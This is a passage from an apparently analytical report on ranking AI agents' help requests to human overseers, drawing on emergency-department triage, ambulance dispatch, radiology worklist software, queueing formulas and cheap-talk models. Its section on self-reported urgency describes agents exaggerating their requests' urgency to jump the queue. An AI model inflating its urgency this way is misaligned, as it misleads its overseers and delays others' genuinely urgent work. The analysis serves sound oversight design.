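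Their choices resembled accumulating priority only early in a patient's wait. At one hospital, each extra minute raised a level 2 patient's odds of being next by about 35% during the first 14 minutes, and by only 0.1% after that. All four hospitals showed a similar drop, after 9 to 18 minutes for level 2 patients and 18 to 20 minutes for level 3. Ding and colleagues suggest that waiting-time targets may cause the drop. The hospitals had to report how many patients they saw in time, and a patient who has already missed the target counts the same after one hour as after three.

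A help desk that promises to answer 95% of requests within ten minutes could give responders an incentive to neglect requests that are already late. Answering a request that is nine minutes old improves the percentage, but answering one that is 11 minutes old does not. If the desk also reported the longest wait in each class of request, responders would have a reason to return to the late ones.

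## How emergency departments and ambulance dispatchers rank cases

Ordering a queue by urgency requires someone to first judge how urgent each request is. Emergency departments and ambulance services make this judgment constantly and with little information, and researchers have measured how often they get it right. A triage nurse can see the patient, but an ambulance dispatcher has only the caller's description, just as a person responding to an AI agent's help request usually has only the agent's description.

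Undertriage means ranking a case as less urgent than it is, and overtriage means ranking it as more urgent. Most studies report sensitivity, the share of truly urgent cases that the ranker marked as urgent, and specificity, the share of non-urgent cases marked as non-urgent.

### The Emergency Severity Index

About 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which ranks patients from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions for the nurse to work through in order.

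1. **Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now?** Examples are help with breathing or an electric shock to restart the heart. A scan doesn't count, because it only helps with the diagnosis. If the answer is yes, the patient is level 1 and the nurse can stop there.
2. **Is the patient at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress?** If so, the patient is level 2. A health worker pricked by a used needle may feel perfectly well but still belongs here, because preventive treatment has to start soon. The nurse has to use judgment: someone with a painful but uncomplicated limb injury can wait with ice and painkillers, while someone in severe pain from a kidney stone should not.
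3. **How many types of resources will the patient need?** Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. A blood test and a urine test count as one type because both are laboratory work, but a blood test and an X-ray count as two. A patient who has lost an inhaler and only needs a new prescription is level 5.
4. **Are the vital signs dangerous?** For an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92% should make the nurse consider level 2 after all.

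The handbook gives the example of a 28-year-old with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. The first three questions put her at level 3. Her heart rate of 120 and low blood pressure raise her to level 2, because she may be bleeding internally from a pregnancy outside the womb.

The index sets no target waits, and nurses are not supposed to consider how crowded the department is. The 2023 version dropped two questions from the second step because nurses had been ranking patients by the number of free beds rather than by their condition.

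### Scales with target waits

The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale gives each level a target for how soon a physician should see the patient. The last column shows arrivals at the hospital that Lin and colleagues studied.

| Level | Target wait | Arrivals per hour |
|---|---|---|
| I, resuscitation | None | 0.08 |
| II, emergent | 15 minutes | 0.66 |
| III, urgent | 30 minutes | 3.75 |
| IV, less urgent | 60 minutes | 2.86 |
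| V, non-urgent | 120 minutes | 0.23 |

In *Implementation Guidelines for The Canadian Emergency Department Triage & Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, Beveridge, Clarke and colleagues (1998) described the time targets as ideals and expected departments to meet them for 95% of level II patients and 80% of level V patients. Nurses should reassess waiting patients every 15 minutes at level II and every two hours at level V. A patient who waits past the target moves up a level. A nurse who thinks a patient looks sick may raise the level on instinct alone, but may not lower it on instinct.

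Few departments meet the targets. El-Baba, Ramos and colleagues (2020) found low compliance at four community hospitals in 2016 and 2017. In *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) Guidelines*, Bullard, Musgrave and colleagues (2017) rejected hospitals' requests for longer targets because the targets exist to put patients in the right order, though they acknowledged that many patients at levels II and III could wait longer without harm. But missed targets weaken the rule about moving late patients up, because if most patients are late, most of them move up and the levels no longer separate them.

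The Manchester Triage System, from England, also has target waits. The nurse chooses a flowchart for the patient's complaint, such as headache, and checks for the signs listed on it, starting with the most serious. The first sign that the patient has determines the level. Since 2004 the Canadian scale has also started from the complaint, using a standard list of 165. Starting from the complaint allows more specific questions than the American index does. For example, chest pain without signs of heart trouble becomes level II if the patient describes it as ripping or tearing, which can mean a torn aorta. But someone has to write and maintain criteria for every complaint.

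### How often triage nurses misjudge urgency

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. They used an algorithm to determine the correct triage level from the care each patient later received. A level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if they later needed a critical treatment, and as overtriaged if they used fewer than two types of resources. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the algorithm's classifications agreed with them 96% of the time.

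By this standard, nurses misranked 32.2% of patients, undertriaging 3.3% and overtriaging 28.9%. They placed only 66% of patients who needed a critical treatment at level 1 or 2, and specificity was 83%. Missing a third of critically ill patients adds little to the overall undertriage rate because there are so few of them.

Many of the errors were small, but Sax and colleagues counted the serious ones separately. About 1% of all patients were seriously undertriaged (for example, placed at level 3 but needing a critical treatment), and 7% were seriously overtriaged (for example, placed at level 2 but needing no resources).

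Judging a ranking by later treatment can also be unfair to the nurse. When level 3 patients were judged by their later treatment to have belonged in level 2, the drug most often involved was concentrated glucose for low blood sugar. About half of the patients given glucose were taking diabetes drugs that can cause low blood sugar. Some may have had normal blood sugar on arrival and become ill while they waited.

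The index also separated patients poorly, since nurses put 61% of them at level 3. Staff need some other way to decide who goes first within a group that large. Undertriage rates differed threefold between hospitals, and Black patients were 18.5% more likely to be undertriaged than white patients after adjustment for age, illness and other factors. The fixed questions evidently leave plenty of room for individual judgment. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses correctly answered the question about high risk, the most open-ended of the four, only about 43% of the time. The California departments used version 4 of the index, so the 2023 version may perform better.

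### Scripted questions and dispatchers' judgment

Dispatchers who use the Medical Priority Dispatch System read questions from a computer script. The answers produce a code with a number from 1 to 33 for the complaint and a letter from A to E for its severity. Code 6D, for example, means breathing problems with severe distress. Further characters add detail. *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 82-year-old woman who has fallen and may have broken a hip. She can receive one of three codes depending on how long she has been on the floor, because the risk of muscle damage grows with time.

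The code describes the case, and each ambulance service decides how to respond to the case. Quebec translates the codes into its own priority levels, from P0 for an immediate threat to life to P7 for cases such as a minor injury to an arm or leg.

In criteria-based dispatch, dispatchers choose most of the questions themselves. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) examines the system in the Swiss canton of Vaud, where the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with at least five years of field experience. They must ask whether the patient is conscious and breathing normally, and otherwise rely on their training. They also assign each call a keyword, but for 60% of ambulance missions in 2011 the keyword was "undefined problem". Sometimes the caller knew too little, and sometimes the dispatcher suspected something serious and sent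 an ambulance without taking time to choose a category. Skipping the category may have been sensible for the patient, but it left the service with poor data about its own decisions.

### The Quebec study and the objection to it

*Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) compared the priority of 96,099 ambulance dispatches around Quebec City with what paramedics found on arrival. It counted P0, P1 and P3 as urgent dispatches, and unstable or potentially unstable patients as urgent cases. The service sent an urgent ambulance to 94.5% of urgent cases (its sensitivity) and to 75% of non-urgent cases (a specificity of 25%).

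In June 2023, experts revised the priorities, raising 102 codes and lowering 24. Sensitivity rose from 94.4% in the second half of 2022 to 95.5% in the same months of 2023, while specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%. The revision seems to have made the system more likely to rate a case as urgent, but no better at telling urgent cases from others.

Scott and colleagues, who work for the organization that maintains the dispatch system, object that the study grouped three very different priority levels together as "urgent". They also argue that dispatchers should respond to the risk apparent during the call, so sending a crew to check the heart of a 60-year-old who reports chest pain is right even if the result is reassuring.

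The objection to lumping is a good one, as the study's own figures show:

| Quebec priority | Dispatches | Unstable or potentially unstable on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | 2,970 | 49% |
| P1 | 36,278 | 33% |
| P3 | 36,641 | 14% |
| P4 | 8,879 | 6% |
| P7 | 11,331 | 5% |

The levels are in the right order, and patients at P0 were about ten times as likely to be unstable as those at P7. For a queue, this order matters more than the 25% specificity, because a queue has to rank cases rather than just divide them into urgent and non-urgent. The order is still far from perfect. A randomly chosen unstable patient has a higher priority than a randomly chosen stable one about 70% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

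The chest pain example is less convincing. Quebec's criteria classed any patient over 35 with chest pain as at least potentially unstable, so the study would normally have counted an urgent dispatch to such a patient as correct. Nicoletta and colleagues repeated the analysis without P3, the most mixed level. Specificity rose to 42.4%, but two thirds of the remaining urgent dispatches still went to stable patients.

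### Other dispatch systems

*Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a Finnish system in which the computer requires dispatchers to ask certain questions and generates the priority automatically. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) examines criteria-based dispatch in Sweden. Dispatchers there need no medical background, but they complete 14 weeks of training and can ask a nurse for help with a call.

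| System | Cases | Urgent on arrival | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, scripted | 96,099 | 20% | 94.5% | 25% |
| Finland, scripted | 6,416 | 13% | 85% | 71% |
| Switzerland, criteria-based | 27,886 | 14% | 86% | 48% |
| Sweden, dispatcher alone | 22,345 | 45% | 54.6% | 67.3% |
| Sweden, with a nurse | 1,158 | 33% | 29.6% | 84.8% |

The table can't show whether scripts work better than judgment, because the studies defined "urgent" differently. The threefold gap between the Swedish and Finnish figures probably doesn't reflect an equal difference in how sick the patients were. Dami and colleagues warn against ranking dispatch systems by such figures because definitions vary.

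The two Swedish rows use the same definition, and the ranking looks worse for calls handled with a nurse, but the study doesn't show that nurses caused this. Dispatchers chose which 5% of calls to refer, with no set criteria, and they probably referred the confusing ones. The study also included only calls that ended with an ambulance, so it left out any caller whom a nurse had safely advised to stay at home. Calls handled with a nurse received the top priority 20% of the time, compared with 43% for the others, which by itself would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The study also gives no reason to expect that a second opinion on difficult cases improves the ranking.

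In the Finnish study, when the caller was not with the patient, the system recorded "unspecific symptoms" and had no non-urgent option, so an ambulance always left with lights and siren. In 88% of these cases, the patient turned out not to need one urgently. A help desk that treated every incomplete request as urgent would probably get similar results. It would take less effort to have software send the request back to the agent for the missing details.

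### What a help desk could copy

A pool could adapt the four questions of the Emergency Severity Index to help requests:

| Question for a patient | Question for a help request |
|---|---|
| Is a lifesaving intervention needed now? | Is serious damage happening now that an answer would stop? |
| Is the patient at high risk? | Could a serious loss become permanent before a routine request gets an answer? |
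| How many types of resources? | How long will the answer take, and who has to be involved? |
| Are the vital signs dangerous? | Do the system's own records show a deadline, a large sum or blocked agents that change the ranking? |

A checkout page that has stopped accepting payments would go to the top after one question. The suspected $5,000 fraud would be urgent because each minute of delay costs $50, which could add up to $1,500 in the time a routine case waits during the busy hour. The deletion of archived records at the end of the month would be routine. The two-dollar coupon would also be routine because the loss isn't serious, though in a busy hour it would probably expire before anyone reached it.

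The pool of human overseers shouldn't copy the part of the Emergency Severity Index that ranks patients with more needs above those with fewer. Patients who need more tests are often sicker, but a help request that takes longer isn't necessarily more important. When delaying any of the requests would do equal harm, the c-mu rule puts the shortest first, which is the opposite of the index's order.

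Someone other than the requester should do the ranking. Patients and callers describe what is wrong, but the priority level is assigned by a nurse or dispatcher, who can apply the same standard to everyone. An agent knows only its own task, so it can't tell whether its problem is worse than another agent's, even if it [describes the problem honestly].

If people ranked the requests, spending 15 seconds on each of the busy hour's 48 would use up all of the five responders' spare time. The Canadian guidelines allow about two minutes per patient when a department is busy. At that rate, ranking the 48 requests would take 96 minutes of staff time. Software would therefore have to do most of the ranking, with people handling the doubtful cases.

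Quebec's separation of codes from priorities is also worth copying. Agents could report facts such as the type of decision, the deadline and the amount at stake in a fixed format, while the manager decides what priority each combination gets. The manager could then change the priorities without changing the agents, just as Quebec revised 126 codes while dispatchers kept asking the same questions.

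The pool could use target waits to check its staffing, much as Lin and colleagues used the Canadian targets to estimate how many beds a hospital needs. Suppose the targets are to answer 95% of urgent requests within five minutes and 80% of routine ones within an hour. If 10% of requests are urgent, five responders would meet both targets even under sustained busy-hour demand, answering about 98% of urgent requests and 85% of routine ones in time. Unrealistic targets would help little, as Canadian hospitals have found. Targets can also draw attention away from cases that are already late, as they may have done in the Vancouver hospitals.

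Agents would be easier to reassess than patients. A nurse has to walk around the waiting room, but software can check every few minutes whether each waiting agent has found the answer, run out of other work or come closer to a deadline. A request's urgency level should change only when the agent's situation changes. If the pool lowered levels whenever the queue was long, its records would show few urgent requests at the times when it was short of staff.

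Low-ranked requests still need an answer. Bullard and colleagues oppose using the Canadian scale to turn patients away, because hospitals admit up to 10% of level IV patients and 4% of level V patients. In a study they cite, only 6.3% of patients could have gone to a family doctor instead, but 88% of all visitors reported the same complaints as those patients. For the same reason, a pool shouldn't let agents go ahead without approval just because their requests looked routine at first.

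### What agents' requests lack

A nurse can measure vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen whatever the patient reports, and they mean roughly the same thing in every hospital. AI agents' help requests have no equivalent. The closest substitutes are records of deadlines, payments and blocked agents. These can show that an agent has stopped or that a payment is large, but not that an agent has misunderstood its instructions, which may be the most dangerous problem.

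The larger gap is in outcome data. Sax and colleagues could check millions of rankings because hospitals record which patients later needed critical treatment. A help desk may record when someone answered a request, but it usually doesn't record whether the delay did harm or whether a faster answer would have prevented it. Without that information, a manager can't tell whether a script's sensitivity is 95% or 30%.

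Even in medicine, most of the evidence is about whether the ranking matched the patient's condition. Dami and colleagues cite a 2002 review that found too little evidence that prioritizing ambulances improves outcomes for conditions other than cardiac arrest. So the long use of these systems doesn't prove that a similar one for AI agents would reduce losses from delays in answering their help requests.

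A pool could start collecting the missing data by recording each request's level, wait and outcome. People who don't know the original level could then rank a sample of a few hundred requests using only the information available when the agents asked, so that the original ranker isn't blamed for events nobody could have foreseen. A separate check of the harm caused by delays would show whether the levels predict it.

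## What happens when requests are ranked wrongly

Putting urgent requests first cuts their average wait in the busy hour from 27 minutes to 1.2 if every urgent request is labeled correctly. But people and software that rank requests make honest mistakes. The California triage nurses had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 83%, and a help desk might well do no better.

### How much misranking costs

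Suppose 10% of the busy hour's 48 requests are truly urgent, and the ranker is as accurate as those nurses. It marks 3.2 of the 4.8 urgent requests as urgent and misses the other 1.6. It also marks 17% of the 43.2 routine requests as urgent, which adds 7.3. The urgent class therefore receives 10.5 requests an hour, of which only 30% belong there, and takes up 10.5 ÷ 50 = 0.21 of the pool's capacity. Cobham's formula gives these average waits:

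marked urgent: 0.902 × 1.2 ÷ 0.79 = 1.37 minutes

marked routine: 0.902 × 1.2 ÷ (0.79 × 0.04) = 34.25 minutes

truly urgent: 0.66 × 1.37 + 0.34 × 34.25 = 12.5 minutes

Ranking still cuts the average urgent wait by more than half. But the third of urgent requests that are wrongly ranked as routine wait 34 minutes, seven minutes longer than they would in order of arrival, because both the correctly ranked urgent requests and the routine ones mistaken for urgent go ahead of them. If each minute of waiting costs $10 for an urgent request and $1 for a routine one, the total is about $1,840 an hour, compared with $2,470 in order of arrival and $1,350 with perfect ranking.

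The same steps work for any ranker. With W for the wait in order of arrival, ρ for utilization and x for the share of all requests marked urgent, truly urgent requests wait on average

W × (1 − ρ × sensitivity) ÷ (1 − ρx)

Ranking shortens this wait only if sensitivity exceeds x, meaning that urgent requests get the urgent label more often than requests do overall. The last two rows of the table use the accuracy of the Finnish and Quebec ambulance dispatchers, with waits in minutes.

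| Sensitivity and specificity | Marked urgent | Marked routine | Truly urgent, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | – | – | 27 |
| 100% and 100% | 1.2 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 66% and 83% | 1.4 | 34 | 12.5 |
| 85% and 71% | 1.6 | 41 | 7.5 |
| 94.5% and 25% | 4.1 | 104 | 9.6 |

The ranker in the last row misses very few urgent requests, but it marks 77% of all requests as urgent, and the few it misses wait well over an hour and a half. Judging a ranker by sensitivity alone hides this problem. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a project to rank patients' written messages at Rwandan health centres. The project's acceptance test at first checked only how many critical cases the software caught. One version passed by catching 97% of them, but it recognized fewer than 1% of the cases that were urgent but not critical, because it labelled almost all of them critical.

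Language models can overstate or understate urgency. When 15 chatbots assessed psychiatric cases in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 763 of their 786 errors overstated the urgency. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate other cases more. In the simulated Indian outpatient department, Gupta and colleagues found that a language model underrated 24.6% of the 248 patients with no medical history on record, mostly by ranking medium cases as low. A manager therefore has to measure a ranker's errors on the pool's own requests.

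Mistakes about length also matter when responders answer short requests first. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) analyzes long jobs mistaken for short ones separately from short jobs mistaken for long ones. In the earlier example with one responder, two-minute requests and occasional 42-minute ones, the average wait is 22 minutes with perfect labels. It rises to 23 minutes if a tenth of the long requests are labeled short, and to 27 minutes if a tenth of the short ones are labeled long. But short requests are nine times as common, so each mislabeled long request adds about twice as much to the average wait as each mislabeled short one.

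### Ranking by probability instead of by label

A ranker can often estimate how likely a request is to be urgent, but a simple label discards that estimate. Argon and Ziya proved in *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (2009) that adding priority classes reduces the harm from waiting if each minute does as much harm as the last. Answering the request most likely to be urgent first reduces the harm more than any fixed number of classes does.

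To see why, suppose the ranker can divide the 37.5 requests it marked routine into doubtful and clear ones:

| Group | Requests per hour | Chance of being urgent | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 10.5 | 30% | 1.4 minutes |
| Doubtful | 12.5 | 10% | 2.5 minutes |
| Clearly routine | 25 | 1.5% | 50 minutes |

Truly urgent requests now wait 5.6 minutes on average instead of 12.5. In a pool this close to capacity, nearly all the waiting happens in the last class, so moving the doubtful requests out of it greatly shortens their wait.

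However, 8% of urgent requests are still in the last class, where they wait 50 minutes. This matters more if each extra minute of waiting does more harm than the last. In Argon and Ziya's simulations of this case, answering requests strictly in order of their probability of being urgent did poorly, while two priority classes and an extension of the generalized c-mu rule did well.

### An index for predicted classes

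Lee and colleagues adapted the generalized c-mu rule to jobs whose class a model has to predict. Their Pcμ rule uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it assigns jobs of each true class to each predicted class. From this the scheduler works out what share of each predicted class belongs to each true class, and uses those shares as weights to average the delay costs and service times. A naive version of the rule would instead treat each prediction as correct.

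Suppose the cost of waiting another minute grows in proportion to the time already waited, and ten times as fast for urgent requests as for routine ones. The naive rule gives requests marked urgent ten times the weight of those marked routine. But only 30% of the first group and 4.4% of the second are truly urgent, so their average weights are

marked urgent: 0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 1 = 3.7

marked routine: 0.044 × 10 + 0.956 × 1 = 1.4

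The ratio is 2.7 under the Pcμ rule and ten under the naive rule. If a request marked routine has waited 30 minutes, one marked urgent goes ahead of it after waiting about 11 minutes under the Pcμ rule, or three minutes under the naive rule. As the labels become less reliable, the Pcμ rule comes closer to answering requests in order of arrival.

Lee and colleagues tested the Pcμ rule in a simulation of content moderation, using real online comments. The software was given which of five demographic groups a comment mentioned but had to predict whether the comment was toxic. It was 88% accurate on average but only 55% accurate on the worst of the ten classes. Toxic comments took longer to review and carried a higher penalty for delay. The Pcμ rule's delay penalty exceeded that of a rule given the true classes, but the excess was about 30% smaller than the naive rule's. They chose the delay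 penalties and review speeds, so the size of the gain is specific to that setup.

They also showed that accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a classifier. Among 500 versions of their model, those with 80–85% accuracy differed by up to 15–20% in the cost of waiting, and some less accurate versions had lower costs than more accurate ones.

The rule depends on an up-to-date confusion matrix. A sudden news event can change which comments arrive and how accurately the classifier labels them, and a new version of an AI agent could do the same with help requests. If the errors are stable, even a bad classifier can be useful, though not one that puts every job in the same class. *Robust Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Classification Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier in which every job labeled "class 2" actually belongs to class 1, an error the scheduler can correct.

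Later work also considers information that arrives after the first ranking. In an example from *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, a moderator can review one post per period, and one text and one video arrive in each. A text waiting for review has a holding cost of 2 per period for five periods. A video has a holding cost of 3 in its first period, then either 0 or 6 per period with equal probability. Ranking by current cost or by expected remaining cost always puts the new video first, although half the videos would have become harmless without a review. Waiting one period to see which videos spread is better.

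The paper's index therefore accounts for what the scheduler may learn by waiting. In simulations with real YouTube viewing data and artificial violation probabilities, a simplified version needed 11–20% fewer reviewer hours than existing methods to prevent the same number of harmful views. The idea suits agents that may find an answer themselves, as long as a short delay does little harm.

A responder may also discover while reading a request that its priority label is wrong. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) examines a rule for jobs whose true priority becomes clear partway through. If a job turns out to be low priority, a threshold determines whether the server finishes it or switches to another. For a help desk, finishing makes sense when little work remains or when the other waiting requests are probably routine too.

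### Ranking software in radiology

Some hospitals use software that examines scans and moves suspected emergencies up the radiologists' reading list. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated this for about a million chest X-rays, using data from a hospital in Hamburg. The table shows the minutes until the report was ready for patients with a collapsed lung, the most urgent of eight findings, and for patients with normal X-rays.

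| Reading order | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal, average | Normal, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| Software, 82% sensitivity | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| Software, 95% sensitivity | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| 82% sensitivity with a cap on waiting | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Perfect software | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

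The software more than halved the average time for a collapsed lung, but the longest time rose from about 15 hours to almost 20, because some missed cases went to the end of the list. Higher sensitivity didn't shorten the longest time, because it still left some cases unflagged and raised the false alarm rate for a collapsed lung from 5% to 20%, which put more scans ahead of those cases.

The cap moved any X-ray that had waited too long to the front of the queue. It cut the longest time for a collapsed lung by more than three hours and added only three minutes to the average. This is a good trade, and a help desk could use a similar cap. As with the Canadian target waits, the cap has to be long enough that most requests never reach it.

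Ranking saves more time when the queue is longer. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, found that triage software helps most in busy departments with few radiologists. In the running example, a ranker with 66% sensitivity and 83% specificity saves urgent requests an average of about 14 minutes in the busy hour, but only 1.4 minutes in the normal hour.

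Results from hospitals vary. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) cites one deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021) found that radiologists opened flagged brain scans sooner for outpatients and inpatients. The difference was not significant for emergency patients, whose scans were probably already near the front of the list.

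Software can also catch human ranking errors. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (2026) covered 848 cases in Wales. Six of the 40 cancers were in the routine queue, where the median wait was up to 26 working days. The software flagged all 40 and raised 23 false alarms. The study only simulated the reordering.

Some studies combine ranking with other changes. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) reported that the average time to finish a chest X-ray report at a Singapore hospital fell from 876 minutes to 82. Times fell by about 90% even for normal X-rays, which reordering alone could not have achieved. Most of the gain must have come from software that drafted the reports, which cut the median time to write one from two minutes to about half a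 minute. Ranking probably helped the 28 critical X-rays, whose average time fell from 81% of the overall average to 51%.

The strongest test is a randomized trial, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026). Radiologists had the software's findings every day, but the software reordered their lists only on randomly chosen days, so the trial isolated the effect of ranking. Among 93,326 X-rays, the median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days both with and without reordering. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis showed no clear difference, at 44 days with reordering and 46 without. Reading an X-ray some hours earlier can't help much if the patient then waits weeks for a CT scan. Similarly, an AI agent would gain little from a quick answer if it then had to wait days for another department.

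### When ranking is not worth its own time

Ranking takes time that a responder could spend answering. In *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?*, Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022) modeled one server who can either serve a new customer directly or first spend time finding out how important they are. They found that ranking everyone is worse than ranking nobody at light and very heavy loads. At light loads there is little waiting to reduce, and at very heavy loads the time spent ranking makes everyone wait longer. Ranking everyone also does badly when nearly all customers are of the same type.

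If all requests take equally long to answer, their model gives a ranking time above which ranking never pays:

share marked urgent × service time × (cost per minute of those requests ÷ average cost per minute − 1)

In the running example, 21.9% of requests are marked urgent, and delaying one of these costs $3.71 a minute on average, compared with $1.90 across all requests. The limit on ranking time is therefore 0.219 × 6 × (3.71 ÷ 1.90 − 1) = 1.25 minutes. A responder working alone who needs more than 75 seconds to rank a request should answer it without ranking it. Even with perfect ranking, the limit would be only about two and a half minutes. In the busy hour, the five-person pool can spare only 15 seconds to rank each request.

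Below the limit, ranking only some requests may be best. Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the server should skip ranking once many customers already known to be less important are waiting, because ranking someone else delays them all. They also cite a study of radiologists by Ibanez and colleagues, in which the benefit of reordering the list did not always make up for the time spent looking for the right case.

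Software largely eliminates the time spent on ranking. The program in the Hamburg simulation needed about a third of a second per X-ray on an ordinary processor. When predictions take more time or computation, a scheduler may not need one for every job. *Sparse Predict and Demote* (2026) studies rules that request predictions for only a small fraction of jobs, including cases where making a prediction takes up time the server could spend on jobs.

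### Where unclassifiable requests belong

Some requests are too vague or unusual to rank. In Sun and colleagues' model, unexamined customers should be served after those marked important and before those marked unimportant, because they are a mixture of both. In the running example, 10% of unexamined requests are actually urgent, compared with 30% of those marked urgent and 4.4% of those marked routine.

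A request that the ranker has examined without reaching a conclusion may be riskier than an unexamined one. Bayizere's KinyaMed design puts critical cases first, then unclassifiable or low-confidence ones, then urgent ones, then routine ones. Unclassifiable cases rank above urgent ones because the system has no evidence that an unclassifiable case can wait. If the software fails completely, it gives no ranking and tells staff to rank cases by hand. Nobody has used the system with patients, so no results show whether this order works.

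Ranking unclassifiable requests below routine ones would be hard to defend, but whether they belong above urgent ones depends on how often they are serious. If delays do the same harm as before, unclassifiable requests should go ahead of those marked urgent only if more than 30% of the unclassifiable ones are truly urgent. Among the Finnish emergency calls with "unspecific symptoms", about 12% needed an urgent ambulance. At that rate, unclassifiable requests would belong just below those marked urgent. A pool without such data could start with Bayizere's order while unclassifiable requests are rare, and check how many were urgent.

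The ranking system also needs a way to detect uncertain rankings. When Bayizere tested an early KinyaMed model on 200 messages, changing the capitalization changed the predicted urgency of 31.5% of them, and adding a single typo changed it for 21%. These rates are rough because the messages came from only nine sentences. Bayizere proposes running the model on both the original message and a slightly altered copy, and sending the case to a person if the results differ. This would catch unstable rankings, but not consistent errors.

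## When requesters report their own urgency

The ranking errors so far were honest mistakes. If agents mark their own requests as urgent and the pool takes their word for it, they also have a reason to exaggerate. The mark shortens the wait and carries no penalty, so a requester gains by marking routine requests too. As more requesters do this, responders can learn less from the mark about which requests are urgent. This is usually called priority inflation.

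Suppose 10% of the busy hour's 48 requests are truly urgent and always carry the mark, and any further marks are exaggerations. Waiting again costs $10 a minute for an urgent request and $1 for a routine one. Cobham's formula then gives:

| Share marked urgent | Marked requests wait | Unmarked requests wait | Time saved by marking | Total cost of waiting per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 minutes | 30 minutes | 29 minutes | $1,350 |
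| 60% | 2.6 minutes | 64 minutes | 61 minutes | $1,410 |
| 90% | 8 minutes | 199 minutes | 191 minutes | $1,640 |
| 100% | 27 minutes | – | – | $2,470 |

In every row, marking a request urgent shortens the requester's wait, and it saves more time as more of the others do it. If everyone else marked everything urgent, a single requester who honestly left a routine question unmarked would wait more than 11 hours. When everyone marks everything, all requests wait 27 minutes, the same as if the mark didn't exist.

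The total harm from delay hardly changes until most requests are marked urgent. When 60% are marked, the truly urgent requests still wait under three minutes, and the exaggerated ones have mostly moved ahead of other routine requests whose delay does just as much harm. A manager who tracks only how long urgent requests wait would therefore notice the problem late, so the share of requests marked urgent is a better warning sign.

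### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. Applied to help requests, it has an agent that knows its request's true urgency, a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent sends a message, and the responder then chooses a level of priority, a. The responder wants a to equal ω. The agent wants slightly more, ω + b, where b is its bias. Each loses the square of the distance from what they want:

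responder's loss = (a − ω)²

agent's loss = (a − ω − b)²

Exact reports can't last in this model. If b is 0.12 and the responder believes every report, an agent with an urgency of 0.40 reports 0.52. The responder learns to subtract 0.12, so the agent adds another 0.12, and so on.

Coarse categories can remain reliable because an agent that exaggerates has to jump a whole category. Suppose the only labels are "low", for urgencies below 0.26, and "high". The responder's best option is to treat each request as having the average urgency for its label, which is 0.13 for low and 0.63 for high. An agent with urgency 0.20 wants to be treated as if its urgency were 0.32. The low label misses that by 0.19 and the high label by 0.31, so the agent honestly chooses low. An agent at exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is halfway between the two averages, so it has no reason to prefer either label and the boundary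 holds.

With more labels, the same reasoning makes each category longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ, then N categories fill the scale when

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since ℓ must be positive, there can be N categories only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. That allows at most seven categories when b is 0.01 and two when it is 0.12. When b is 0.25 or more, there is only one category, and the responder learns nothing from the message. The top category is always the widest, so the labels are least precise for the most urgent requests.

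The model assumes that the agent and the responder partly agree, since the agent wants only somewhat more priority than it deserves. A requester that always wants to be first, however minor its problem, shares no such interest with the responder, so its urgency marks carry no information, as in the last row of the table above.

### Language models as senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026) put language models in the sender's position. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected 12,000 messages. In the table, an information score of 1 means the messages fully revealed the state, and 0 means they revealed nothing about it.

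| Bias | Categories possible in theory | Information score, theory | Information score, models | Upward shift at the bottom of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
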